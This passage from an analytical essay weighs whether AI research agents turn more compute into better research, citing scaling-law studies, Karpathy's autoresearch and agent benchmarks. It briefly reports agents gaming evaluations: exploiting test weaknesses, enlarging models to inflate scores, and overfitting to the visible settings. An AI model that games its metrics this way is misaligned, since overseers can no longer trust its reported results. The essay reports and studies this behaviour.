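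Improvements in data, on the other hand, may suit automated researchers well. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, noted that many of them look like ones a program could find by training on different data and comparing the results. But these improvements are also the most likely to lose value as compute grows. Carefully chosen training text helps a small model because its capacity is limited, while a large model can learn from almost any useful text, and strict filtering leaves so little that the model has to be trained on the same pages many times.

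*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) compared data filters of different strictness for models that learn from images with captions, using training runs of 32 million to 640 million examples. In the shortest runs, the best filters kept only the top 10% to 20% of the data. As the runs got longer, the advantage of the strictest filter shrank quickly, and one popular filter eventually did worse than no filter. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) extends the argument. According to *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, the paper claims that filtering helps at small compute budgets, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter.

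These results are the clearest support for the premise that gains shrink as compute grows. A developer can still keep some of the value by choosing how strictly to filter for each compute budget. Matching the filter to the budget is a slightly more general discovery than any one filter.

### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the opposite effect. They asked which changes to language models account for the large efficiency gains of the past decade, and whether those gains are the same at every scale.

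They began with small changes to the Transformer. In a model of 3.6 million parameters, they replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Going back to an older activation function (the simple function that each artificial neuron applies) raised the compute needed by a factor of 1.17. An older way of encoding word order raised it by a factor of about 1.44, and an older schedule for slowing the model's learning raised it by a factor of less than 1.05.

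Then they undid four such changes at once. If the gains multiplied, the older model should have needed 3.43 times as much compute, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues compare testing an old component in a modern model to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would perform worse there than in the original car, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. The result weakens the hope that agents could match hardware by finding many small gains. Sixteen gains of 1.11 times each should multiply to about 5.3 times, but they would give only about 1.5 times if they overlapped as much as the four changes did.

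For the larger changes, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes on web text. The largest Transformer had about 29 million parameters. To reach a loss of 5.3, the Transformer needed about 10¹⁵ FLOP and the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much. To reach a lower loss of 4.4, the Transformer needed about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP and the LSTM needed 26 times as much.

The power law that described Primer's savings explains why the factor grows. As before, the loss is *l* = *a* × *c*^(−*k*), although Gundlach and colleagues first subtract 1.9, the error they estimate that no model could avoid. Give the old method the constants *a*₁ and *k*₁ and the new one *a*₂ and *k*₂. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives the efficiency gain:

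*g* = *c*₁ / *c*₂ = (*a*₁ / *a*₂)^(1/*k*₁) × *c*₂^(*k*₂/*k*₁ − 1)

If the exponents *k*₁ and *k*₂ are equal, the last term is 1 and the gain is the same at every scale. This was roughly true of Primer, and Gundlach and colleagues found nearly equal exponents for the modern Transformer and the version with four changes undone. For the Transformer and the LSTM, however, the fitted exponents are 0.093 and 0.067, so the gain grows as compute to the power 0.39. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4.

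If compute grows fivefold a year, an advantage of this kind grows by a factor of about 1.9 a year. A laboratory that kept the old method would be two years behind when the gain was 26, and it would fall nearly five months further behind each year after that.

The other large change was in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more training data. A 2020 rule from Kaplan and colleagues favoured bigger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers working on a model called Chinchilla found that developers should scale up model size and data equally. The two rules give similar results at around 10²⁰ FLOP, but the newer rule is almost 10 times as efficient at the largest scale Gundlach and colleagues considered. They calculated this from published formulas rather than measuring it.

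To estimate total progress, Gundlach and colleagues extended their fitted lines to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the level that the long-run trend in compute reached in 2025. The total gain over an LSTM was a factor of 21,400. Replacing the LSTM with a Transformer contributed a factor of 846, and the newer rule for dividing compute contributed a factor of nearly 10. Together, these two changes account for 91% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Everything else they counted, including eight years of refinements to the Transformer, contributed a factor of about 2.5.

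They trained their LSTMs with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and their Transformers with at most 10¹⁸, so the estimate extends the lines by five orders of magnitude or more. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips. The power laws fit the data closely within the range of the experiments, but nobody knows whether they hold far outside it. Kaplan's rule was also extrapolated from small models, and later researchers traced its error partly to their size. The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers but have hardly tried with LSTMs.

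Gundlach and colleagues estimated a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 in the first version of their paper, and a 3,360-fold gain in a revised version. To test how much the revised estimate depends on the slopes, they made the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller. The estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860, so the exact total is very uncertain, but the two big changes accounted for most of the gain in every variant. An earlier study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol also found that Transformers improve faster with compute than LSTMs do. There is good evidence that the Transformer's lead grows with compute, but only weak evidence of how large that lead is today.

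The paper may even understate how much a discovery's value depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts models, which send each word through only a few of the network's many parts, have a constant advantage of a factor of 2. Forethought cites two other papers, one estimating a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other a factor of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both, the advantage keeps growing with compute.

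### Why both sides can use this finding

This finding supports the case against, because it shows that much of the seemingly steady progress came from adding compute to a few discoveries. Forethought calculates that if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have improved by a factor of 155 from 2017 to 2025 instead of 21,400, doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of that smaller gain would still have come from the Transformer. On this record, agents that produced only small refinements to an existing design would add very little.

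Measured progress also depends on the baseline. If developers keep adding compute to a modern mixture-of-experts Transformer, its efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year. Its efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer doesn't grow, because Gundlach and colleagues assume that gain is constant. Forecasters who measure progress against an old method can therefore report rapid improvement even in years without new inventions.

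On the other hand, hardware could not have produced these gains without the ideas. On the same extrapolation, an LSTM trained with 10²³ FLOP would do only about as well as a Transformer trained with a little over 10²⁰, so a laboratory that kept using LSTMs at that scale would have wasted more than 99% of its compute. Discoveries of this kind, including any made by a research agent, become more valuable each year as compute grows, contrary to the premise that gains fade.

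Such a discovery wouldn't contradict the bitter lesson either. A technique that reaches today's results with less compute will usually reach better results with more, so people who expect compute to win should also expect developers to adopt the technique and scale it up. The largest laboratories may gain the most, because copying a published technique is quicker than building a data centre. After OpenAI showed with o1 that training a model to reason at length works, other developers adopted the approach within months.

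A discovery's value also depends on whether someone would have found it anyway. Forethought argues that scale-dependent methods become easier to find as compute grows, because their advantage becomes too large to miss. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000, and researchers would notice. On this view, an automated researcher would mostly bring discoveries forward by a few years, which would still be very valuable to the laboratory that got there first.

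But the same reasoning can also make automated research look more promising. If each new level of compute makes new methods worth finding, the past is a poor guide to how many remain. Forethought imagines a pause in the growth of compute at 10³² FLOP, during which agents might find many methods that don't work at today's scales. Forethought concludes that scale-dependence could reasonably raise or lower estimates of future progress at constant compute.

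Ho thinks on balance that automated research is less likely to lead to runaway improvement than he did before, though he still gives about a 15% chance to software progress of five orders of magnitude in a year. Models of this feedback loop depend on how much efficiency improves when cumulative research effort doubles. If efficiency more than doubles, each generation of AI researchers speeds up progress enough for the loop to accelerate. Ho's higher estimate of software progress makes this seem more likely. But if much of that progress came from scaling up a few methods, earlier researchers contributed less than the models assume, and the loop is weaker. He adds that better data might escape the constraint, for example if agents could build better environments for reinforcement learning.

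### Do methods found at small scale hold up?

Researchers usually test new ideas on small models, which leads them to overrate some ideas and underrate others. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Other ideas look useless in small models but turn out to matter in larger ones. For example, training with human ratings, or training a model to reason step by step, would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2.

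Human researchers have a mixed record of finding improvements that hold up in later tests. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, a 2021 paper by Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google, re-tested many published changes to the Transformer in a shared codebase and found that most did not meaningfully improve performance. Gundlach and colleagues similarly found that papers proposing an improvement reported much larger gains than later papers that tested it alongside others. A high failure rate among agents' ideas at larger scale would therefore not distinguish agents from human researchers.

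Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic ran the most direct test of an agent's ideas at a larger scale in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They gave agents the problem of training a strong model when the only available supervisor is a weaker one. AI safety researchers study this problem as a stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The weak model had about 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one about 4 billion. The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the weak teacher's performance (a score of 0) and that of the strong model trained on correct answers (a score of 1).

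Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on data about which chatbot replies people prefer, and their best score was 0.23. Nine copies of an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours in all and costing about $18,000. The copies proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared results on a forum. People started each copy in a different direction. Without this, the copies soon converged on a few similar ideas and did worse.

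The agents also exploited weaknesses in the test. On mathematics problems, for example, they noticed that the most common answer was often the right one. Wen and colleagues used the preference data for the main experiment because it was harder to exploit. But they let the agents submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which they acknowledge made the problem worse.

The researchers then tested two of the agents' ideas on new data, allowing changes to settings but not to the methods. The best idea worked for both mathematics and code. The other, which relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, worked for mathematics but failed for code, where those guesses were much less accurate.

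Finally, Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' better ideas with Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, on Anthropic's production training system. The method, which had scored 0.78 in the small experiments, estimates how often the weak teacher is wrong on different kinds of example and corrects its labels to match. The best version improved the result by half a point, which could have been due to chance. They attribute this to the large model's preferences between pairs of replies, which the method relies on and which were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they asked for those preferences in the wrong way.

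This result supports the claim that agents' discoveries don't last, but it comes from one attempt with one method, and the model, the data and the training system all changed at once. Isolating the effect of scale would require changing only the size of the models and repeating the test at several sizes. The transfer to code failed even though the models stayed the same size. Wen and colleagues conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit particular features of the data and models they came from. That problem can arise whether or not compute grows.

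AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system (2025), uses language models to propose changes to computer programs and automatic tests to score them. It found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication used in training the company's Gemini models. According to the company, this made the operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Because AlphaEvolve worked on part of the real training system, the saving doesn't depend on a small experiment predicting what happens in a large one.

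But a 1% saving is also very small. At current growth rates, hardware provides the same gain in a little over two days. The two figures imply that the operation took up only about 5% of training time, so even eliminating it entirely could not have shortened training by more than that. The saving recurs with every training run that uses the code, and 1% of a run that costs $1 billion is $10 million. AlphaEvolve probably saved many times what it cost but hardly affected the rate of progress.

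Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a successful human discovery of the same general kind. AdamW, the usual choice for years, scales each weight's update separately. Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix and evens out the update's strength across directions, so that a few directions don't dominate.

Jordan and colleagues developed Muon on small models, and Liu and colleagues (2025) made it work on large ones. According to *MuonAll* (2025), this required adding a standard penalty on large weights and adjusting the update size for each parameter. Liu and colleagues used the modified version to train Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). They found Muon about twice as efficient as AdamW, according to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026).

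Muon's gain over AdamW seems to stay roughly constant as compute grows. In *Muon* (2025), a paper on using the optimizer with mixture-of-experts models, Muon needed 48% to 52% of AdamW's compute to reach the same loss, and its advantage was slightly larger in bigger models. Gundlach and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues' finding that the scaling exponent barely changed.

Some evidence suggests that Muon's advantage grows with compute. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) analyzes a simplified learning problem mathematically and derives a much steeper curve for Muon than for plain gradient descent, the simplest optimizer. Experiments on language models also suggest a growing advantage. But the proof compares Muon with gradient descent, while developers choose between Muon and AdamW, so it doesn't establish that the factor of 2 grows.

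By the catch-up formula, hardware growth matches a twofold gain in about five months, but developers kept adopting Muon long after that. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 and two generations of the Chinese company Zhipu AI's GLM models among those pre-trained with it, and *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) describes optimizers of this type as beginning to replace AdamW. More compute gave these companies no reason to return to AdamW, because a constant gain, like Primer's, saves more compute in larger runs.

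## Whether research agents turn more computation into better research

The case for automating AI research treats research agents as a general method in Sutton's sense, so their results should keep improving as computation grows. If an agent loses today to a good engineer or an older search program, that doesn't refute the claim, because the methods that won in Sutton's examples were also behind for years. The relevant evidence is how an agent's results change when it gets more computation.

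### Clune's prediction

Clune (2019) extended the lesson to the design of learning systems in *AI-GAs*, published the same year as Sutton's essay. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, compares two routes to general AI. On the manual path, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one and combine them into a single machine. Clune lists more than fifty candidate blocks, including convolution, attention and external memory, and calls the list very partial. On the other path, an AI-generating algorithm learns as much as possible for itself, including the architectures, the learning rules and the environments its agents train in.

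Clune argues from a pattern in the history of machine learning. Researchers first try to program a system by hand. When that proves too hard, they hand-code some parts and let a learning algorithm combine them. Once they have enough data and computation, they let the algorithm learn the whole system. Computer vision went through all three stages, and Clune expects machine learning's own methods to go through them too. He cites Sutton's essay in support.

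This is the wide reading of "by our methods, not by us", and Clune offers evidence for it that Sutton did not. When Clune wrote, architectures found by search held the records on CIFAR and ImageNet, and programs were increasingly choosing training settings that people used to choose. He granted that architecture search took a lot of computation, but so did training deep networks in 2010.

That evidence now looks weaker, since the designs that won those records did not shape the models that followed. Clune could reply that he also expected the manual path to produce better systems in the near to middle term, as hand-designed features did in vision before 2012. But this prediction is hard to test because it has no date. He also argues that Darwinian evolution, a very simple algorithm, produced human intelligence, so an algorithm of this kind can work. But as he says himself, evolution used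 an unfathomable amount of computation, so the example doesn't tell us whether the approach can work with the computation people will have.

Clune's argument depends on a program that gets better at designing as computation grows. With more hardware, the architecture searches of 2016 to 2019 could only try more designs, but language models might also propose better ones.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

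Karpathy, who was one of OpenAI's founding employees, released his research loop in March 2026 under the name autoresearch. The agent may edit a single file, the 630-line script that defines and trains a small language model. It may change anything in the script, including the architecture, the optimizer and the batch size, but it may not touch a separate file that prepares the data. A person writes the agent's instructions in plain text, including what to leave alone and when to stop. The loop then repeats four steps:

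1. The agent reads the current script and the results of earlier experiments, and changes the script.
2. The new script trains a model for exactly five minutes on one graphics chip.
3. The script measures the model's validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text that it did not train on. Lower is better. The measure doesn't depend on how a model divides text into tokens, so it allows a fair comparison between different designs.
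4. If the number beats the best so far, the change stays and the next experiment builds on it. Otherwise the agent goes back to the previous script.

At five minutes a run, one chip can do about 290 experiments a day. The time limit also determines what counts as an improvement. A change that slows each training step has to make up for the lost steps within five minutes, and a change that helps only large models or long runs will look useless.

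Karpathy ran the agent for about two days on a 12-layer model. According to gu-log's blog post *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. These changes also worked on a 24-layer model. Karpathy had already tuned the code carefully, but the changes still cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a drop of about 11%, or about 0.6% per change on average.

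The gains added up, whereas the effects of the four changes that Gundlach and colleagues undid mostly overlapped. The keep-or-revert rule probably helped, because it measures each change on top of all the earlier ones and so does not count any gain that an earlier change already provided.

Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, reported a 19% improvement from 37 experiments after running autoresearch overnight on a model trained on company data, according to *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) in Fortune. Karpathy expects all the leading laboratories to adopt the approach. He imagines swarms of agents that tune small models and move the best ideas to larger and larger ones, while people "(optionally) contribute on the edges". He concedes that the training code of a leading laboratory is far more complex than his 630 lines, but considers handling that complexity an engineering problem.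 His plan depends on ideas from small models also working in large ones, and they often don't.

### Is it AutoML?

Some critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, which is partly right. One analyst reduced the loop to a file the agent can modify, a metric it can test objectively and a time limit for each experiment. Zoph and Le's 2016 program had close equivalents: a string that described a network, accuracy on held-out images and a fixed training schedule.

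Karpathy answered that neural architecture search as it existed then was "totally useless by comparison". His agent is a language model that writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and has internet access. Kahn adds that an agent, unlike an AutoML system, can read research papers and form a hypothesis.

On the forum Hacker News (2026), a reader asked Karpathy what the agent had done to deserve the name "autoresearch" rather than "autotune". Karpathy pointed to a second round of experiments, which cut the training time again, from 1.80 hours to 1.65. He had told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a public project in which people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The agent did a lot of tuning, but it also wrote code for new architectural features, some of which helped.

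A fixed menu of options would have contained those features only if somebody had added them. However, the agent seems to have found the ideas in a project where people had already tried them, after Karpathy told it where to look. The round shows that an agent can bring in and adapt other people's discoveries, which is a useful part of research, but it is weak evidence that an agent can make its own.

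Agents have also begun to contribute to the competition itself. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted four recent contributions credited to AI agents as of April 2026. The competition is a good place to look for progress because its public history shows roughly how much human effort each improvement took. It also produced Muon, which developers of large models later adopted.

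For the bitter lesson, the effect of putting a better language model into the loop matters more than the dispute over the name. The evolutionary search that found AmoebaNet changed its candidates at random, and on today's chips it would make the same random changes faster. In autoresearch, the agent's proposals should improve if a developer replaces the backbone model with a stronger one and changes nothing else. Companies spend billions of dollars improving language models for other purposes, and research agents benefit without being redesigned.

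Architecture search gained little from growing compute because larger training runs used up the increase, leaving no room for more trials. An agent built on a stronger language model might learn more from the same number of trials.

The claim is empirical, and it covers only one of the ways to apply more computation to an agent. A developer can train a stronger backbone, let the existing one reason for longer, or let the agent run more experiments. An agent might benefit from one of these but not the others.

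### Stronger backbones

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) tests the critics' comparison. The researchers, several of whom have long worked on AutoML, ran nine methods on Karpathy's task. They gave each method 24 hours of training time on one graphics chip, in five-minute trials, and repeated every run three times.

Four of the methods use no language model. TPE, for example, compares settings that gave good results with settings that gave bad ones, then tries more like the good ones. CMA-ES keeps a best guess for all the settings and estimates how far to move from it and which settings should change together. These methods adjusted 14 settings that a program had extracted from Karpathy's script, within ranges that the researchers chose. Four other methods used a language model. One, a version of Karpathy's agent, could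 rewrite the whole script, while the other three could only pick values for the same 14 settings.

The ninth method, Centaur, is a hybrid. CMA-ES runs the search, but in 30% of trials a language model receives the settings CMA-ES proposes, its internal estimates and the recent results, and can choose different settings.

Karpathy's original script scored about 0.991 bits per byte. TPE reduced that to 0.9768 and CMA-ES to 0.9785, while random choice reached 0.9873. The results of the two methods that Ferreira and colleagues ran with several backbones were:

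| Backbone model | Agent that rewrites the script | Share of the agent's runs that ran out of memory | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 0.9910 | 19% | 0.9766 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion parameters | 0.9814 | 12% | 0.9763 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9826 | 3% | 0.9767 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 5% | 0.9739 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that classical methods still win, and that language models work best as a complement to them. For the bitter lesson, how the agent's results change with its backbone model matters more than which method won. With the smallest backbone, the agent made no improvement. With the 27-billion-parameter model it achieved about two thirds of TPE's improvement, and with Opus 4.6 about 99%. That last gap, 0.0002, is much smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so it would be fairer to call the result with Opus 4.6 a tie.

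The progress was uneven, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two smaller Gemini models did no better than the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. One of the smaller models, Flash-Lite, produced working code so rarely that 87% to 94% of its trials failed.

A stronger backbone also helped only when the agent could write code. When Karpathy's agent had to pick values for the 14 settings, it scored 0.9908 with the smallest model and 0.9904 with the 27-billion-parameter one, worse than random choice. It settled early on a narrow range of values. The other two methods limited to these settings proposed models too big for the chip's memory about as often as random choice did, although they had access to every earlier failure. These results give some support to Karpathy's distinction, because an agent confined to AutoML's kind of search space lost to AutoML and gained almost nothing from a better model.

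The results for Centaur are harder to interpret. Its improvement with Opus 4.6 suggests that a strong backbone helps the hybrid too. But with the smallest model intervening in 10% of trials instead of 30%, Centaur reached 0.9744, nearly as good as with Opus. When the 27-billion-parameter model handled 80% of the trials, Centaur did much worse than CMA-ES alone. In the run examined in detail, the language model made 32% of the proposals but only 25% of the improvements. It seems to have helped mainly by making the search more consistent, since repeated runs of Centaur with the 27-billion-parameter model varied far less than those of CMA-ES.

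The experiment covers one task, with three runs per method, and all the best scores lie within about 0.004 of each other. Ferreira and colleagues gave the agents no tools or internet access. Karpathy had named such access as one of the advantages over AutoML, so this may understate what agents can do, but the comparison also leaves out the computation that the language models used. TPE needs almost none, so a comparison of total computation would favour it over Opus 4.6.

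Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *AI4AI-Bench* that a five-minute script is too far from real research. They gave agents ten research repositories, each with a different kind of training algorithm, such as preference optimization or pruning (removing weights from a trained model). An agent had four hours on one chip to improve the algorithm and could test its ideas with a quick approximate measure. The researchers then ran the agent's code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the result with a test that the agent could not run. On their scale, an uninformative model scores 0, the repository's original algorithm 0.1 and a perfect result 1.

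Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.250, and Claude Sonnet 5, from the tier below, averaged 0.145. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.191, against 0.135 and 0.117 for two other versions of GPT-5.6. The choice of model matters on these tasks, although the Claude and GPT models ran in different harnesses, so comparisons between the two companies' models are less reliable. Scores were low overall, with a mean of 0.166 across all 290 attempts, and 124 attempts ended with something worse than what the repository started with.

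### Longer reasoning and longer runs

Chi and colleagues also varied how much the models reasoned before acting, using the effort levels that developers provide. As effort rose, the mean score went from 0.094, slightly worse than leaving the code alone, to 0.196. The share of submissions that changed the learning procedure, for example by altering the objective or the update rule, rose from 8% at low effort to 64% at high effort. The rest adjusted things like training budgets and settings. Submissions that changed the learning procedure averaged 0.226, against 0.126 for the others.

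This is one of the better pieces of evidence that agents can turn computation into research, because the backbones stayed the same and only the amount of reasoning changed. It doesn't prove that changing the algorithm caused the higher scores, since the stronger systems may just have made such changes more often. The best configuration was Opus 5 at medium effort, which scored 0.288, so more reasoning did not always help the strongest model, though that score comes from only ten attempts.

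In other experiments, the gains stopped. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning. In each, an agent has to improve one component, such as an optimizer, without changing the rest of the code, and the improvement has to work in at least three settings. The agent receives the code of at least three strong human methods. On each measure, the worst of these methods scores 0 and the best scores 50. The best human methods average 42.6 overall rather than 50, because different methods usually win in different settings.

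The best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 28.1 at its first test and 36.0 after up to three tests. It fell short of the human methods in most areas, but beat them in optimization and theory, by 50.1 to 41.3, and in robotics, by 45.6 to 41.7. Lyu and colleagues limited the size of the submitted models because agents could otherwise raise their scores by making the model bigger, and a few beat the best human method that way. Making the model bigger is consistent with the bitter lesson, but it is already a well-known way to improve results.

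The researchers then gave agents much more computation on a few of the faster tasks. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro, they sampled many independent first attempts, allowed more rounds of experiments, and evolved a population of solutions. They also trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B, on the results of its own experiments. On the easier tasks, more samples and more rounds often raised the best score, but the gains soon levelled off. On a harder deep-learning task, the agent did not match the best human method in these tests, even with the extra computation.

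For the evolutionary and training methods, the agent could see its results in only two of the three settings. Its scores held steady or rose in those two but fell in the hidden one. The extra computation had gone into fitting the visible settings, much as it did when the agents in Wen and colleagues' study exploited weaknesses in the test.

These results show a ceiling for particular backbones from early 2026, but not whether a stronger backbone would reach a higher ceiling or just reach the same one sooner. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) addressed this more directly by studying how a model's abilities affect what it gains from a longer run. They covered ten model versions and 71 tasks in ten categories, using two existing collections of long tasks, AutoLab and EdgeBench. The tasks include training models, making code run faster on graphics chips, games and formal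 mathematics.

They recorded the best score that each agent had reached at several points during its run, and fitted the average for each model and category with a curve:

*q* / (1 − *q*) = *e*^*A* × (*τ* / *τ*₀)^*κ*

Here *q* is the predicted score, between 0 and 1, and *τ* is the computation used so far as a share of the full budget. *τ*₀ is the share at the first measurement, *A* sets the score at that point, and *κ* sets how fast the score grows. The left side is the score expressed as odds, and doubling the computation multiplies the odds by 2^*κ*. If *κ* is 0.5, doubling the computation would raise a score of 0.40 to about 0.49, but a score of 0.90 only to about 0.93, because 0.90 is already close to the maximum of 1.

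Zheng and colleagues summarised each model's abilities in five numbers derived from its scores on 29 unrelated benchmarks. In their equations, both *A* and *κ* depend on these numbers, with different weights for each category of task. A model's abilities can therefore affect both where it starts and how much it gains from extra computation. In formal mathematics, for instance, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 began with similar scores, but their scores diverged as the runs went on.

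The curves, fitted to the early part of each run, predicted the later average scores with a typical error of 2.31 points out of 100. Assuming no further progress gave an error of 3.10, and fitting a separate curve to each model without information about its abilities gave 2.52. Including that information therefore reduced the error by only about 0.2 points.

The average score across the ten categories rose from 38.3 at an early checkpoint (40% of the budget in AutoLab, four hours in EdgeBench) to 44.9 at the end of the run. Over the same period, the share of models that improved on a typical task fell from 83% in the first interval to 48% in the last. Part of the rise in scores is automatic, because an agent's best score so far can never go down. The falling share is more informative and fits the levelling-off that Lyu and colleagues saw.

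A model can stop improving because it has already made most of its gains. On AutoLab's system-optimization tasks, three models had made at least 91% of their later gains after using 60% of the budget, while GLM 5.2 had made only 71.5%. Zheng and colleagues designed a rule that stops a run when further progress looks unlikely. In replays of recorded runs, the rule saved about a third of the time and lowered the final score by 2.4% on AutoLab and 3.3% on EdgeBench. For these models, much of the last third of the computation therefore added little to the score.

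This study comes closest to the premise about general methods but supports it only weakly. Each category had only four or five models, which is very few for finding out which of 29 benchmarks correlate with continued progress. The models also differ in many ways besides the computation used to train them. The researchers have not yet released their own records of the AutoLab runs, so nobody else can repeat the whole analysis.

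An agent's progress can also stall for reasons unrelated to its underlying model. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji et al., 2026) describes a run on a chip-programming task with a budget of a billion tokens. The agents made their last improvement after 231 million tokens. They kept declaring their solutions optimal, and in 98% of the final 1,500 sessions they used no tools. After each restart, an agent resumed the conversation in which it had decided to stop, so it mostly used the extra computation to repeat that decision.

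Zhang and colleagues wrote a harness that starts every agent afresh, with a short summary of the evidence and a specific assignment. On four large programming tasks, it trailed the best rival harness after 175 million tokens but led on all four after 700 million. Most of these comparisons rest on a single run, because a run can cost thousands of dollars, and the tasks are software engineering rather than AI research. Still, the results suggest that small-budget experiments can be misleading about which harness is better. They also show that turning more computation into progress still depends partly on human design, which complicates the idea that agents scale by themselves.

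### Choosing which experiments to run

Researchers who try ideas on small models have to decide which results justify a run that uses more compute. Lyu and colleagues tested whether agents can make such decisions on five tasks about training language models. Their benchmark normally gives an agent three full runs with a model of 345 million parameters. In this experiment, the agent could divide the compute for two of those runs among up to 20 tests, choosing from four model sizes from 51 million to 345 million parameters and deciding how much data to train each on.

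Four of the five agents did worse with this freedom. The fifth, GPT-5.4, improved, although it used little of its budget. Claude Opus 4.6 spent its budget faster and faster, but its results still got worse. An agent could have spent its budget on the two full runs it would have had anyway, so the lower scores come from the agents' choices, such as relying on small runs that gave them little information.

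Extra experiment compute won't help much if the agent uses it badly. These agents did poorly at promoting ideas from small models to large ones, which is also a problem for Karpathy's plan, in which agents do the same. Giving agents web search, explanations of the human methods or background theory helped little, and ordinary repeated attempts gained as much. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the agents have enough knowledge but struggle to turn it into informative experiments.

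The models in this test date from early 2026, and five tasks is a small sample. An agent can be good at proposing changes but bad at deciding which to test at scale, so a stronger backbone model may or may not fix this weakness. Nobody has yet repeated the test with a series of stronger models.

### What would show that agents pass or fail

A clean test would keep the task, the harness and the experiment compute the same and change only the backbone, using several generations of models whose training compute is known. Ferreira and colleagues' experiment is close to this. Repeating it would take three 24-hour runs on one chip for each backbone, plus the cost of the language model. Somebody could run it with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to see whether the agent that rewrites the script then outperforms TPE.

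Agents would pass the test if each generation did better than the last and their lead over classical search kept widening, after counting the language model's own computation. They would fail if their results levelled off while the same backbones kept improving at other tasks. One generation without progress would not be enough to decide, as the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 show.

The task must also leave room for improvement. The best methods on Karpathy's task finish so close together that a five-minute run may not allow much better results, in which case even a brilliant agent could only tie with TPE. In an extreme example from Zhang and colleagues, four methods reached practically identical scores early in their runs on a puzzle about packing 26 circles. Researchers could avoid this by scoring each method on its efficiency gain in a larger training run that the agent never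 saw. That would also expose improvements that work only in small models.

For experiment compute, the test is whether stronger agents gain more from each additional chip-hour. Better results from a bigger budget aren't enough, because random search also improves with more compute. An agent that can divide a budget between small and large runs should at least match a fixed schedule, since it could copy the schedule. If successive generations of agents beat the schedule by growing margins, that would be good evidence that they can turn more computation into better research.

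Passing the test would still leave some doubt about the cause. A newer backbone has usually been trained with more compute, but also on more recent human research, and either could make it better at research. To separate the two, one would have to train models of different sizes on the same text and give each the same research problem.

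## Whether language models are the kind of method Sutton meant

A research agent's backbone model learned about machine learning mostly from papers, code and forum posts that people wrote. If the agent's good ideas come from that writing, progress from one generation of agents to the next may depend on human researchers as much as on computation. The bitter lesson would then give much less support to the case for automating AI research. Sutton wanted agents that make discoveries as people do, and he doubts that language models are the way to get them.

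### Sutton on language models

Many people cite Sutton's essay as a reason to scale up language models. When Patel raised this in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, Sutton answered that the models fit the essay in that they clearly use massive computation and will keep benefiting from it until they reach the limits of the internet. But he said they are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge. Adding more of that knowledge improves them, which feels good, as it did to the researchers in his historical cases. He expects systems that learn from experience to surpass them, which would make language models another method that relied on human knowledge and was overtaken.

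Sutton uses "experience" to mean what happens to an agent when it acts. In pre-training, a language model learns to reproduce what people wrote in given situations, so in his view it learns what people would say rather than what would happen. He also denies that it has a goal, because predicting the next word changes nothing outside the model. He argues that without a goal, the model has no right answer to check its knowledge against.

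Patel suggested that a model could start from human text and then learn from experience. Sutton replied, much as he had in the essay, that the two could be combined in principle but that in practice researchers get locked into human knowledge, and he admitted he was speculating about why. His objection is therefore partly about researchers' habits, and it may not apply to a program that designs learning systems. Such a program has no career invested in language models, though it may pick up the preferences of the people whose papers it learned from.

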